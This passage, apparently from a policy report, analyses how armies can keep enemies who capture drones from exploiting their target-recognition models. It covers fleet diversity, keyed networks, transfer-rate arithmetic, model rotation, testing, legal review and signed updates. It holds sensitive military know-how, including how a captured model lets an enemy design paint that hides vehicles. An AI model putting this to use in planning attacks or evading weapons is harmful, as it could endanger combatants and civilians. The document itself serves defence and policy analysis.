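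An army could test fairly cheaply whether the keys are worth the expense. It would give its testers one complete drone, including its key and weights, and have them paint a truck so that the drone fails to recognise it. It would then fly drones with other keys at the same truck. If the paint works nearly as well against those drones, the army is paying for thousands of training runs and getting little more protection than a single model would provide.

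## Fielding different models so that one capture does not expose all

Besides using a secret key, an army can make the drones in a fleet differ by training several models for the same task and loading different ones on different drones. An enemy who recovers a drone and reads everything on it has white-box knowledge of only part of the fleet.

Fleet diversity means keeping several model variants in service at the same time, with one on each weapon. An ensemble puts several models on one weapon and combines their answers, as in the scheme with four keyed networks. An ensemble may be harder to fool, but anyone who captures the weapon gets all of its models. Rotation replaces the fleet's models over time, and an army can combine it with diversity.

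### The monoculture argument

The case for diversity comes from a dispute about Microsoft. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, the same viruses and worms could attack most of them at once. They called this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed debate, Dan Geer warned of cascades in which each infected computer attacks others, which is easiest when all of them are exactly alike. Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money, and that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchasing and maintenance rather than buy many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them.

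Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the report, later found three flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the argument understated the cost of the extra expertise. Finally, he considered two systems little better than one, and sometimes worse, because an intruder can enter a network through its weakest part.

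Drones from one production line carry the same board, camera and model file, so they have fewer of these accidental differences than office computers do. Schneier's point about the weakest part hardly applies to them, because fooling one drone does not give the enemy access to the others. Even two variants can help. Suppose a drone that recognises a truck has an even chance of hitting it, so the army needs two drones per hit on average. If the truck's paint fools half the fleet, the army needs four, and if it fools the whole fleet, no number is enough.

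Cost remains a good objection, but software can generate some kinds of diversity automatically. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called a monoculture combined with automated diversity a very sensible defence. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code differently on different machines. An army could likewise keep one type of drone and use one training program to produce many different models for it.

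### How much of the fleet one capture exposes

Suppose a fleet has k equally common variants, and the enemy develops a disguise using one of them. Let t be the transfer rate, the chance that this disguise also fools a drone with another variant. The disguise then works against

1/k + (1 − 1/k)t

of the fleet. The first term is the captured variant's own share, and the second is what the enemy gains from weaknesses that the variants have in common.

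| Variants | t = 0.05 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 32.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 6.9% | 26.5% | 51% |

The exposed share can't fall below t, however many variants the army adds. At t = 0.5, going from ten variants to fifty lowers the share by only four percentage points. Making the ten variants more different from one another would lower it far more.

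Fielding variants in unequal numbers also weakens the protection, because the enemy is most likely to capture the most common one. If half the drones carry one variant and ten others are on 5 per cent each, the eleven protect the fleet about as well as 3.6 equally common variants would. At t = 0.05, the average capture exposes 31 per cent of the fleet.

The enemy will also keep capturing drones. If it already has j of ten variants, the next readable drone contains a new one with probability (10 − j)/10. Collecting all ten takes

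10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29

readable captures on average, although the enemy has five of them after only six or seven. At one readable model per 1,000 losses, the full set would cost the army about 29,000 drones. If the computers are unencrypted and the rate is one in 100, it would cost 2,900. Diversity therefore buys time but doesn't make the fleet immune.

The army can also choose how the exposed drones are distributed across sectors. With ten sectors of equal size and t = 0.05, it could send one variant to each sector, which would simplify supply. One capture would then expose every drone in that sector and 5 per cent of those elsewhere. If the army mixed all ten variants in every sector, the same capture would expose 14.5 per cent of the drones in each. The overall share exposed is the same, but mixing prevents the enemy from making one stretch of road safe for its trucks.

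### Sitatapatra's keyed networks

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for lowering t by making networks differ internally. Its example is a firm that sells cameras with the same network to banks and households, which would let a thief buy the home version and practise on it. The method adds two small components, a detector and a guard, after each of the network's main layers, and a key sets the details of both.

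Like the Taboo Trap, the detector raises an alarm at unusual activations, but it first applies a polynomial to each activation x and checks the result against a threshold. The polynomial and the threshold are part of the key. One key in the experiments was 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, and another was 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3. For non-negative activations, the first allows values up to about 0.28 and the second up to about 10.9, so the two networks must represent the same pictures with very different numbers.

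The guard strengthens some channels (groups of activations that respond to the same pattern) and weakens others. It also multiplies each channel by a fixed random number between 0 and 1, derived from the key. Networks with different keys then tend to learn different weights.

The researchers altered pictures to fool one network, then tried them on another with the same design but a different key. These are their CIFAR-10 results for the larger of their two networks, which recognised about 94 per cent of unaltered pictures.

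| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked network | Accuracy with the other key | Alarms with the other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small steps | 7% | 61% | 0.3% |
| Smallest alteration that works | 4% | 77% | 8% |
| One medium step | 19% | 30% | 20% |
| One large step | 12% | 24% | 93% |
| Optimised, with large alterations | 3% | 21% | 96% |

Small alterations often failed to transfer, while large ones transferred well but usually set off the alarm. Medium ones neither transferred reliably nor set off the alarm reliably. For the attack with many small steps, t was roughly 0.4, so about 46 per cent of the drones in a fleet with ten such keys would still be exposed.

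The key itself contributed less than readers might infer from the table. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points scored 15 per cent against the same optimised attack, compared with 21 per cent for the keyed network. Most of the protection against large alterations therefore came from the alarm. This matters for trucks because paint is a large alteration, and an alarm is of limited use to a drone without a link.

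The keys must also differ enough in the activations they allow. The key 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 allows activations up to about 0.22, close to the first example's limit of 0.28. In a test on handwritten digits, attacks built on a network with this key worked almost as well on a network with the first key, but attacks built on the first did not transfer as well to the second. The number of useful keys is therefore much smaller than the number of polynomials. Shumailov and colleagues suggest dividing a mass-market product into perhaps several dozen families, as some makers of pay-television cards did, because a separate key for every cheap unit would be impractical. The keys add 0.6 to 7.5 per cent to the computation, which a drone could handle.

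### A different copy for every user

Training a network again can produce a fairly different model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, trained ten networks with the same design and data but different random choices. Attacks built on one network succeeded against another between 5.4 and 27 per cent of the time, depending on the attack and the image set (CIFAR-10 or German road signs). Each copy took about an hour to train on one data-centre processor.

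They also proposed a faster method that adds a different decoy component to each copy of one original network. The component changes the network's outputs so that an attacker's search leads to weaknesses that only that copy has. In its best form, the method reduced successful transfers to between 0.5 and 9.2 per cent. It needed no new training and only two kilobytes of storage per copy.

The faster method assumes that users can't read the weights. A captor who can read them would find the decoy and the original network as separate parts. It could then set the decoy aside and look for weaknesses in the original, which every drone in the fleet contains. Separately trained networks share no such part, so they are the safer choice for weapons. Even so, the low rates at which attacks transfer between them may be too optimistic, because these attacks looked for the smallest alteration that works,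 and a crew with a paintbrush can make much larger ones.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, made an assumption closer to capture, that the attacker has the weights of one model. They trained sets of three to eight networks together and penalised them for sharing weaknesses. For each pair, the training program alters a picture x in the direction that most increases the error of model j, and then adds a penalty if the error of model i also rises:

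max(Lᵢ(x + ε∇Lⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0)

L is a model's error, ∇Lⱼ is the direction that is worst for model j, and ε sets the size of the alteration. Eight networks trained in this way still recognised 93.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. When the attacker used one network's weights in a strong 20-step attack, the other seven averaged 89.9 per cent accuracy. Counting every error as a successful transfer gives t = 0.101, so the formula predicts that one capture exposes 21.3 per cent of the set. Abdelnabi and Fritz report an average accuracy of 78.7 per cent for all eight networks, including the captured one, which is exactly the share the formula predicts will not be exposed.

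Against an attack that went much further past the minimum, the seven other networks averaged 79.1 per cent. Networks given ordinary adversarial training, separately and from different starting points, averaged only 8.3 per cent against the same attack when it was built against another network in their group. Training a model to resist an enemy who knows it may therefore do little to make it different from other models, and an army that wants both resistance and variety would have to train for both.

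The joint method becomes difficult for large sets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 28 pairs for eight models to 1,225 for fifty. For sets of more than four models, Abdelnabi and Fritz compared only three randomly chosen models at a time.

### Attackers who combine several copies

An enemy that captures several variants can look for one disguise that fools them all. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this on a set of four networks. Attacks built on two of them reduced both to zero accuracy, but the other two still recognised 91 to 97 per cent of the pictures. When attacks were built on three, the fourth still recognised at least 97 per cent. Only an attacker with all four could defeat the whole set. Combining captured models gave the attacker no advantage against the rest.

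Copies with decoys fared worse, because averaging their outputs cancels the decoys and leaves the original network they share. The attacks' success rate rose steadily with the number of copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, improved the method by strengthening the decoy for pictures that were very easy or very hard for the network to classify. The success rate then levelled off at about 15 per cent, even with forty copies. They could run a second kind of attack with at most ten copies, and couldn't tell whether its success rate would level off. The improved method still leaves the original network on every device, where a captor could find it.

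All these attackers could adjust every pixel, whereas a truck can have only one coat of paint. A single pattern that fools ten different detectors may be much harder to find than one that fools a single detector, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Tracing a disguise to the captured model

An army that sees a new disguise on enemy trucks would want to know which of its model variants the enemy used to develop the disguise. It knows which drones failed to return, but not from which of them the enemy extracted the model.

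Shumailov and colleagues found that attacks on Sitatapatra networks often carried traces of the key. They trained a program on 5,000 altered pictures, then tested how well it could identify which of four keys each of 10,000 new pictures came from. Chance alone would give 25 per cent accuracy. The program was right 72 per cent of the time for a simple one-step attack, but only 40 per cent for a mixture of three attacks.

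*Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes deliberately building traces into each copy by adding a small "tracer" network beside the main classifier. The tracer is easy to fool, so an attack tends to exploit it. An investigator runs the altered picture through every copy's tracer and picks the copy whose tracer responds most strongly. With five copies, this identified the source up to 98 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 50 per cent when an attacker combined two copies, but recovered to 97.5 per cent when the main classifiers also differed. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) uses a different watermark in each copy for the same purpose.

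These methods would probably work poorly on a battlefield. The attackers in Fang's tests could only query the model, but a captor who has read the files can ignore the tracer. The traces are also slight changes to pixels, few of which would survive paint, dust and distance.

If the fleet's variants are truly diverse, the army has a simpler way to identify the captured one. It can run photographs of the disguised truck through every variant and see which ones fail. If t is 0.05 and the variants fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that a disguise developed on one of ten variants fools none of the other nine, so that only the captured variant fails. At t = 0.5 that chance is 0.2 per cent. The test takes little effort, and it also shows how much of the fleet the disguise defeats, even when it can't identify the captured variant.

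### What several models cost

Aucsmith's airline must buy spare parts and train mechanics for every type of aircraft. Model variants avoid most of this expense because they are files that run on the same board, and the factory can load them at random. The larger difficulties are in testing and in learning from mistakes.

Each variant needs its own safety tests, since two models with the same average accuracy may mistake different civilian vehicles for military ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a variant makes this mistake less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error, so ten variants need about 3,000. Running fewer trials per variant would make it more likely that an unsafe variant enters service, and civilians would bear much of that risk.

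Some variants will be worse than others. Suppose the best model recognises 90 per cent of undisguised targets and nine others recognise 85 per cent. A mixed fleet then averages 85.5 per cent, 4.5 points below the best model, even before any capture. After a capture, let q be the share of targets with a disguise that always fools the captured variant, and t the chance that the disguise also fools another variant. A fleet that uses only the best model, once captured, recognises 0.90(1 − q) of targets. At t = 0.05, the mixed fleet recognises about 0.855(1 − 0.145q), which is better once q exceeds 6 per cent. At t = 0.5, q has to exceed about 10 per cent. A mixed fleet is therefore the better choice unless the enemy rarely uses captured models.

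Fielding different models also makes pilots' experience less useful. A crew that flies the same model every day learns that it confuses trucks with sheds, or loses its target in low sun. If the next drone may carry any of ten models, those lessons may not apply.

After a drone hits the wrong vehicle, investigators have to know which model variant it carried. The army therefore needs a record that links every serial number to a variant, and it has to keep that record from the enemy. If the fleet carries ten variants in equal numbers, each flies only about a tenth of the sorties, so a rare fault in one of them takes longer to find. But once investigators find a fault that only one variant has, the army can ground a tenth of its drones instead of the whole fleet.

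### Whether many makers provide real diversity

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, applied the monoculture argument to weapons. They observed that there is often only one "best" model for a dataset, which makes that model a predictable single point of failure. They proposed evolving network structures in simulated environments, by varying them and keeping those that perform well, so that an adversary couldn't predict the result. The same process could produce several different networks for one task. They didn't expect companies or universities to do this work, because both reward performance more than survivability.

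Their paper reports no experiment with such networks. Unpredictability alone would help little, since a captor can read a network's structure along with its weights. The proposal would be more valuable if the evolved networks had different weaknesses, but networks with different structures may still share weaknesses if they are trained on the same pictures. Every structure would also have to run fast enough on the onboard computer.

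Feldman and colleagues' warning about public models is more immediately useful. They expect a public model's weaknesses to remain after developers adapt it to a military task, because developers usually change only a small part of the network. An enemy can download the public model and study it for weaknesses without capturing anything.

Ukraine's many makers of guided drones may provide less diversity than their number suggests. CSIS found that they often start from public software and images, and that some can train on the defence ministry's data. If two companies adapt the same public detector using overlapping images, the transfer rate t between their products could be high. At t = 0.5, fifty such companies would protect the fleet hardly better than ten. Public sources give neither the transfer rates between makers nor the share of drones that use each base detector, so the real number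 of variants is unknown.

Varying how the drones work probably helps more than varying who makes them. A disguise that hides a truck from a detector searching along a road may do nothing against a thermal camera, or against a simple tracker after a pilot has marked the truck. The ministry could find out how much its suppliers' detectors differ by testing them all on the same photographs of disguised trucks. If most fail on the same photographs, the ministry could pay some suppliers to start from another base network or collect their own footage. Training on only part of the existing data would be cheaper, but it made RAND's spare models easier to fool.

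## Replacing models faster than the enemy can exploit them

Fielding several variants slows an enemy who keeps capturing drones, but to stay ahead for longer, an army has to keep issuing new models. Rotation means doing this on a schedule, whether or not the army knows of a capture. It works if the new model reaches the drones before the enemy has a countermeasure to the old one, and if that countermeasure doesn't also work on the new model.

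### What an update changes

Replacing a key should be the fastest kind of rotation, but most of the keyed image defences described earlier need retraining for each new key, so changing the key saves little time compared with replacing the model.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new examples, is much cheaper than training a new model from a random starting point, but the result closely resembles the model that the enemy captured. A new model is more likely to have different weaknesses, especially if the engineers also change the architecture or the training pictures.

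Developers can also update a drone's autopilot, radio or navigation software without changing its recognition model. Such an update may make the drone much better, but a disguise that fooled the model will still fool it afterwards. Journalists who report a "software update" for a drone seldom specify which of these components changed.

### The exposure window

Suppose that each version of a model serves for R days and that the enemy captures a readable copy on day c. The enemy then needs E days, the exploitation time, to put a working countermeasure in the field. The countermeasure arrives on day c + E and works until the army replaces the version, so the exposed share of the version's service is

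max(0, (R − c − E)/R).

With c = 2 and E = 21, a version that serves for 56 days is exposed for the last 33, or 59 per cent of its service. A version that serves for 21 days is never exposed, because the army withdraws it two days before the countermeasure arrives. The table gives the exposed share for other values, with capture still on day 2.

| Days in service | E = 7 days | E = 21 days | E = 42 days |
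|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 | 68% | 18% | 0% |
| 56 | 84% | 59% | 21% |
| 180 | 95% | 87% | 76% |

Halving a long replacement interval may achieve little. If E is 21 days, cutting R from 180 days to 90 lowers the exposed share only from 87 to 74 per cent. Most of the benefit comes as R approaches c + E.

How soon the enemy captures a readable model depends on how many drones the army loses. If one in every 1,000 lost drones yields a readable model, an army that loses 500 drones a day can expect the first such capture after about two days. If it loses only 50 a day, the first capture takes about 20 days on average, and a version that serves for 41 days may never be exposed. A small fleet of well-protected aircraft may not need to rotate its models to guard against capture.

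The exploitation time is harder to estimate because the owner does not see the steps involved. The enemy has to carry the wreck to a laboratory, read the computer, find a disguise that works and get paint or nets to its crews. An army that assumes this takes three weeks and replaces its models every 21 days has no exposure if it is right, but 57 per cent exposure if the enemy needs only a week.

The enemy also gets faster with practice. Engineers who have read one drone's computer know how to read the next one, and they have their test photographs ready. They can start by trying their old disguises on the new model, which takes only hours. A replacement interval that was short enough for the first version may therefore be too long for the fifth.

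### When the new version keeps the old weakness

So far the calculation has assumed that every countermeasure stops working on the day the army loads a new version. Let s be the chance that a countermeasure to one version also works against its successor. If the enemy already has a countermeasure to the previous version when a new one arrives, the average exposure becomes

(s × min(R, c + E) + max(0, R − c − E))/R.

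At s = 0.05, exposure is about 5 per cent on the 21-day schedule and 61 per cent on the 56-day schedule. At s = 0.5, the figures are about 50 and 79 per cent. Replacing models more often can't reduce exposure below s, just as adding variants to a fleet can't reduce it below the transfer rate. If an army's versions are so closely related that s is 0.5, half of its service would be exposed even if it replaced its models every day.

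Fine-tuning tends to produce closely related versions of a model because it starts from the old weights and usually changes them only slightly. If none of the new training pictures shows the enemy's disguise, nothing in the training pushes the model to handle the disguise better. Suppose the old model gives a plain truck a score of 0.9 and a disguised one 0.1, and the drone attacks anything above 0.5. If fine-tuning on other footage shifts scores by no more than 0.2, the disguised truck reaches 0.3 at most and the new version still misses it. The new version may still do better than the old one on every test its makers run.

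Retraining can counter a disguise if the engineers have pictures of it. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining on vehicles with reflectors. But an army can usually collect such pictures only once the enemy has begun using the disguise, so some damage occurs before the model can be retrained.

None of the experiments described earlier measured s for successive versions of a target detector. The closest figures come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who found that between 5.4 and 27 per cent of attacks transferred between networks they had trained separately. Fine-tuned versions of a network have more in common than separately trained networks do, so s is probably higher for them, and paint may transfer better than small changes to pixels.

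An army can estimate s before it releases a new version by having testers develop disguises against the old model, with full access to its weights, and then try them on the new one. According to CSIS, Ukraine's defence ministry already has a validation set that shares no material with the training data and includes tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. These pictures test whether a model copes with ordinary concealment. To test whether an old weakness has survived, the ministry would have to add disguises that fooled the previous version.

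An army could also keep separately trained models in reserve. It might fine-tune its current model every few weeks to keep up with new vehicles, and switch to a reserve model every few months or when it suspects the enemy has found a weakness. Reserve models go out of date, but engineers can fine-tune them on recent footage just before release.

### How often Ukrainian developers update their software

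Ukraine probably retrains military recognition models faster than any country did before the war, but few exact retraining intervals are available. CSIS reports that engineers upgrade their models continuously and retrain them frequently against decoys and camouflage, but it does not give an interval in days. The table lists the timing that is on record.

| System | What developers update | Timing | Basis |
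|---|---|---|---|
| Zvook acoustic sensors | Sound recognition | About a week to collect data on a new threat | CSIS |
| NORDA's Underdog guidance module | Guidance software | Fifth version by summer 2025 | The New York Times |
| Bumblebee drone | Flight and guidance software | Repeated updates from December 2024 to April 2025 | Pilots who spoke to The New York Times |
| TFL-1 guidance module | Module software | Remote updates, no interval | Startup Reporter, on the product |
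| Hornet drone | Design | "Promptly" | Russian sources cited by Militarnyi |

Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has the clearest update interval. When Russia fields a new type, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training. It then has to train the model before upgrading all the stations remotely. The stations are on Ukrainian territory, where Russia can seldom capture one, so the developers need to update them only to improve accuracy.

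NORDA Dynamics offers a closer example of a weapon that the enemy collects. The New York Times reports that its founders started the company in 2024, spent much of that year testing a prototype, and had reached the fifth version of the software by summer 2025. Five versions in at most about 18 months is roughly one every three or four months. If each version served for 110 days, with c = 2 and E = 21, it would be exposed for 79 per cent of its service. The known improvements, longer range and the ability to chase moving targets, were also improvements in performance, and the new versions may have kept many of the old weaknesses.

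The Bumblebee's makers seem to have moved faster. During its combat trials they logged and analysed data from each mission, then sent the brigades updates that drone teams could download remotely. Their technicians also answered pilots' questions on the messaging app Signal. One pilot recalled that the drone needed a professional pilot at first but said a beginner could now fly it. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* describes the TFL-1, The Fourth Law's guidance module, as allowing over-the-air updates, but this doesn't establish how often front-line units install them.

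These updates come from the manufacturers, each with its own software and schedule. A Ukrainian soldier may have ten different software systems on one tablet or phone, according to Breaking Defense. No public source describes a central office that decides when every drone must stop using an old model.

In these accounts, developers made updates to extend range, hit moving targets or recognise new threats. No account describes an update made because the enemy had captured a drone. The Hornet comes closest to an exception. Russian industry sources cited by Militarnyi believe that its makers watch how Russian forces respond to it, including their countermeasures, and adjust the design accordingly. The makers would then be responding to what Russian soldiers do, which they can see from their own missions without knowing what Russian engineers have learned from captured drones.

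### The data for a new version

A developer who wants to release a model every three weeks needs recent footage at least as often. Ukraine now supplies it through two government platforms. In one of them, Brave1 Dataroom, which the defence ministry built with the American software company Palantir, companies train and test models on visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets. The recordings cover different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Insider's *General AI* reports that in May 2026 more than 100 companies were using the platform to train over 80 models. These figures don't show how often any of the companies releases a new version.

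Dataroom mainly serves interceptor drones, which shoot down Russian drones, often over Ukrainian territory, so the interceptors' wrecks tend to fall where Ukraine can recover them. Avengers Labs is more useful for models that fly into Russian-held areas. It has about five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, most of them from Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine opened Avengers Labs to up to 12 British companies in September 2026.

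The age of the footage matters as much as the amount. Resilience Media describes Ukraine's newer arrangement as training on continuously updated, near-real-time data, whereas foreign companies had earlier worked with historical data. Newer data could shorten the time between a striped truck first appearing on a road and a model learning to recognise it. Each maker still has to select suitable pictures because, according to Breaking Defense, even the type of camera affects how well a model learns.

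Russia is building a similar service. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has begun giving drone developers data on the combat use of drones. Ukraine should therefore expect the models it extracts from Russian wrecks to go out of date faster too.

### What is known about the enemy's exploitation time

The Bumblebee provides rare evidence of how quickly an enemy can study a captured weapon. Its combat trials began in the winter of 2024–25, with flights near Kupiansk in December. In April 2025 the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, Dmitry Kuzyakin's firm, issued an analysis of one that Russians had recovered near the front. A second Russian report followed in May. According to The New York Times, the author of that 49-page report, Aleksandr Lyubimov, listed several "childhood flaws" but concluded that there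 were no effective countermeasures and expected none soon.

About five months after the first known flights, and at least a month after Russian engineers obtained a specimen, a well-informed Russian analyst knew of no countermeasure. More than six months after the first report of a captured Hornet, Kuzyakin announced that his engineers had run its software, but he named no countermeasure either.

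If exploitation really takes six months, even NORDA's pace is fast enough that the drones would be flying a new version before enemy engineers understood the old one, though each new version would have to remove the old weakness. But an army would be unwise to plan on six months. A Russian unit with a good disguise would have kept it out of published reports, and Lyubimov's analysis doesn't appear to have included the Bumblebee's model. An unencrypted computer like the one in the Molniya would also let the captor skip the slowest step. Going from capturing a drone to painting trucks to fool its model in three weeks is plausible if the files are unencrypted and the engineers have done it before.

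Some of the Russian findings also remained true after software updates. Lyubimov judged the Bumblebee poorly protected against weather, and it had no night camera. A Ukrainian pilot said that a new generation of the drone would have a stronger airframe and night optics. Until then, a Russian driver could avoid the drone by travelling after dark, whichever version of the model it carried.

### Project AMMO

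The US Navy has published more exact figures for retraining than any Ukrainian developer. Its Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines. The Navy began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. According to Verdict, it did so because its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or new environments.

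The main difficulty was that the seabed varies from place to place. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit explained in Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. A model trained in one place may therefore mistake fishing traps for mines in another. Five companies supplied tools for tracking, changing and redeploying models. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them to the operators.

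Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that this cut the time for an update by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors, says retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. The accounts give different times for the old process, but in both, each step now takes about a week or less. The Navy evidently values the result. It awarded Domino $16.5 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and later a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Baird Maritime reports that the later contract could let underwater drones learn new types of mines in days.

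According to Domino's figures, a new model takes 12 days from start to finish, down from 18 months. An army that began work when its model was captured on day 2 could replace it on day 14, nine days before a countermeasure with E = 21 arrived. With planned rotation, the interval between replacements can be shorter than the production time, because engineers can prepare the next version while the current one is in service.

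An army could not simply apply these figures to attack drones. The Navy retrieves its underwater vehicles and can load new models between missions, and it has far fewer of them than Ukraine has FPV drones. Its engineers retrain models for a new seabed or mine, which they can collect images of, whereas developers may not know which weakness the enemy will exploit after a capture. AMMO shows that a large military organisation can retrain and redeploy a model within two weeks, but not that the new model resists attacks developed against the old one.

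A Navy official argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* that the Navy needs registries of which model to use in which environment. A drone army that rotates its models would need the same kind of record, plus the date when crews must stop using each version.

### Testing and legal review

Fast rotation leaves less time to test whether each new version is safe. If each version needs the 300 or so error-free trials suggested earlier for a variant, a 21-day schedule requires about 5,200 trials a year. Engineers can run many of these overnight on recorded footage, but they need fresh recordings. If they keep adjusting versions to pass on the same footage, the model will eventually perform better in the test than on the battlefield.

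The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires developers to retest a weapon after they change it, including when they update its software. They must repeat earlier tests on the new software to check that its safety features still work (regression testing), and examine any new behaviour separately. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though The New York Times points out that it doesn't define them.

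The US Army's evaluations of the Bumblebee V2 interceptor are an example of retesting. Janes reports that soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division tested the first version, the company upgraded the software and hardware in response, and the Army then held another evaluation to measure the improvement. Repeating such field trials for every new set of weights would make a three-week schedule very difficult to meet. It would be more realistic to run automated regression tests on each version and hold field trials for larger changes.

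Crews can find some remaining faults if the army introduces a new version gradually. If a fault spoils one flight in 50, and 100 drones each fly the version once before the rest of the fleet receives it, the fault has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once. These first flights should have a pilot who can break off the attack. An army shouldn't test for such faults with drones that choose their own targets near civilians.

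Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review of new weapons, but doesn't specify how much retraining makes an existing weapon new. If every new set of weights needed a full review lasting months, an army couldn't lawfully replace its models fast enough to stay ahead of the enemy. But if retrained models needed no review, it could get a detector with few false alarms approved and gradually retrain it into one with many.

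A workable compromise is for the lawyers to approve limits as well as a particular model. The limits would cover the targets, the places of use, the human's role and the highest acceptable error rate for civilian vehicles. New weights that pass the agreed tests could then enter service without another full review, but adding a type of target or removing the pilot's confirmation would require one. This depends heavily on good tests, but it seems better than a slow review of every version, which would encourage developers to keep using a model that the enemy already knows how to fool.

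### Old versions left in stock

A developer can release a new model on time while thousands of drones still carry the old one. Those drones may be in depots, in boxes near the front or with crews who have no connection. Some crews will also put off an update because they know how the old version behaves and trust it.

Even a minority of drones updated late can undo much of the benefit of frequent replacement. The 21-day schedule with c = 2 and E = 21 has no exposure if every crew updates on time. But if 30 per cent of sorties use the previous version throughout the next 21 days, the countermeasure works against them for 19 of those days, and 27 per cent of all sorties are exposed. Getting the last crews to update would then help more than shortening the interval.

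The simplest remedy is to load the model just before launch rather than at the factory. Stored drones then have no model to go out of date, and an enemy who overruns a depot finds no models to extract from them. But each crew needs a computer that holds the current version, and the army has to protect that computer too.

Developers could also give each version an expiry date, after which the drone stops running it. But this could leave a cut-off unit without weapons when it needs them most. It would be safer for the drone to fall back to manual control, or to let the crew override the date after a warning. A strict expiry date is easier to justify for a drone that selects its own targets, since its makers may have withdrawn the old version for mistaking civilian vehicles for targets.

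### Protecting the update channel

Any system that can replace the model on thousands of drones is a tempting target. An enemy that could insert its own file might make the drones ignore its vehicles or attack the wrong ones, doing more damage than it could by capturing drones one by one.

The standard protection is a digital signature. The developer has a private key, which never leaves its premises, and every drone carries the matching public key. Before releasing an update, the developer uses the private key to compute a signature from the file. The drone checks the file and the signature with the public key, and rejects the update if even one bit has changed. A captor can use the public key to check signatures but not to make them.

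A digital signature meets Kerckhoffs's requirements unusually well. Even if the enemy knows the method, captures a drone and reads everything on it, they cannot forge an update for the other drones. They can alter the captured drone, but its owner has already lost it.

Developers need other protections besides signatures. An old version still has a valid signature, so an enemy who can reach a drone's update channel might send it last month's model, for which a countermeasure exists. The drone should therefore store its latest version number and reject anything older. The whole fleet also depends on keeping one private key secret. The key's owners can keep it on an offline computer and require two people to approve each use, but they need a way to replace it if it leaks.

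Updates need encryption as well as a signature, because anyone who intercepts an unencrypted file has the new weights on the first day. Encryption protects the weights only as long as the enemy has no device that can decrypt updates. With a captured crew laptop whose login still works, the enemy could download each new version as it appears, without capturing any more drones. An army has to cut off lost computers quickly, and it shouldn't give an attack drone a login that works after launch.

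The enemy may also try to block updates. If jamming or an attack on the server delays a 21-day replacement by ten days, the old version stays in service for 31 days and is exposed for 26 per cent of that time, with c = 2 and E = 21. Crews near the front need another way to receive the file, such as a memory card from headquarters. The drone can run the same signature check on the card's file, so headquarters doesn't have to trust the courier.

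Finally, a signature identifies who approved a file but doesn't guarantee that the file is safe. This matters more as weapons makers let outsiders contribute to their software. In July 2026 the Ukrainian maker of I-SEE, a system for shooting down drones, began letting outside engineers add features that previously only the company could change, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine gave its drone-killer system an “app store”*. More contributors can mean faster updates, but each one also gives an enemy another chance to tamper with the software before anyone signs it.

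## Hardware protection, and the comparison with AI models on phones and laptops

An army that replaces its models every few weeks relies on the enemy needing longer than that to exploit a captured one. Hardware protection, also called tamper resistance, can lengthen the time needed by making the drone's computer harder to read. It also guards against copying and disclosure, which robust training, diversity and rotation do not. American policy requires tamper resistance for some exported weapons.

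Armies reveal little about how they protect their drones' computers. Phones, laptops and servers offer better evidence, because researchers can buy them, attack them and publish the results.

### Encrypting the stored weights

Encryption turns a model file into what looks like random numbers, and only a computer with the right key can turn it back. An enemy who finds only the encrypted file learns little beyond its size. But the drone can't recognise anything with encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt them into working memory before it looks for a target and keep them there until the flight ends. Encryption therefore protects the model only while the drone isn't using it, and only if the key is kept where the enemy can't get it, which rules out a file next to the model.

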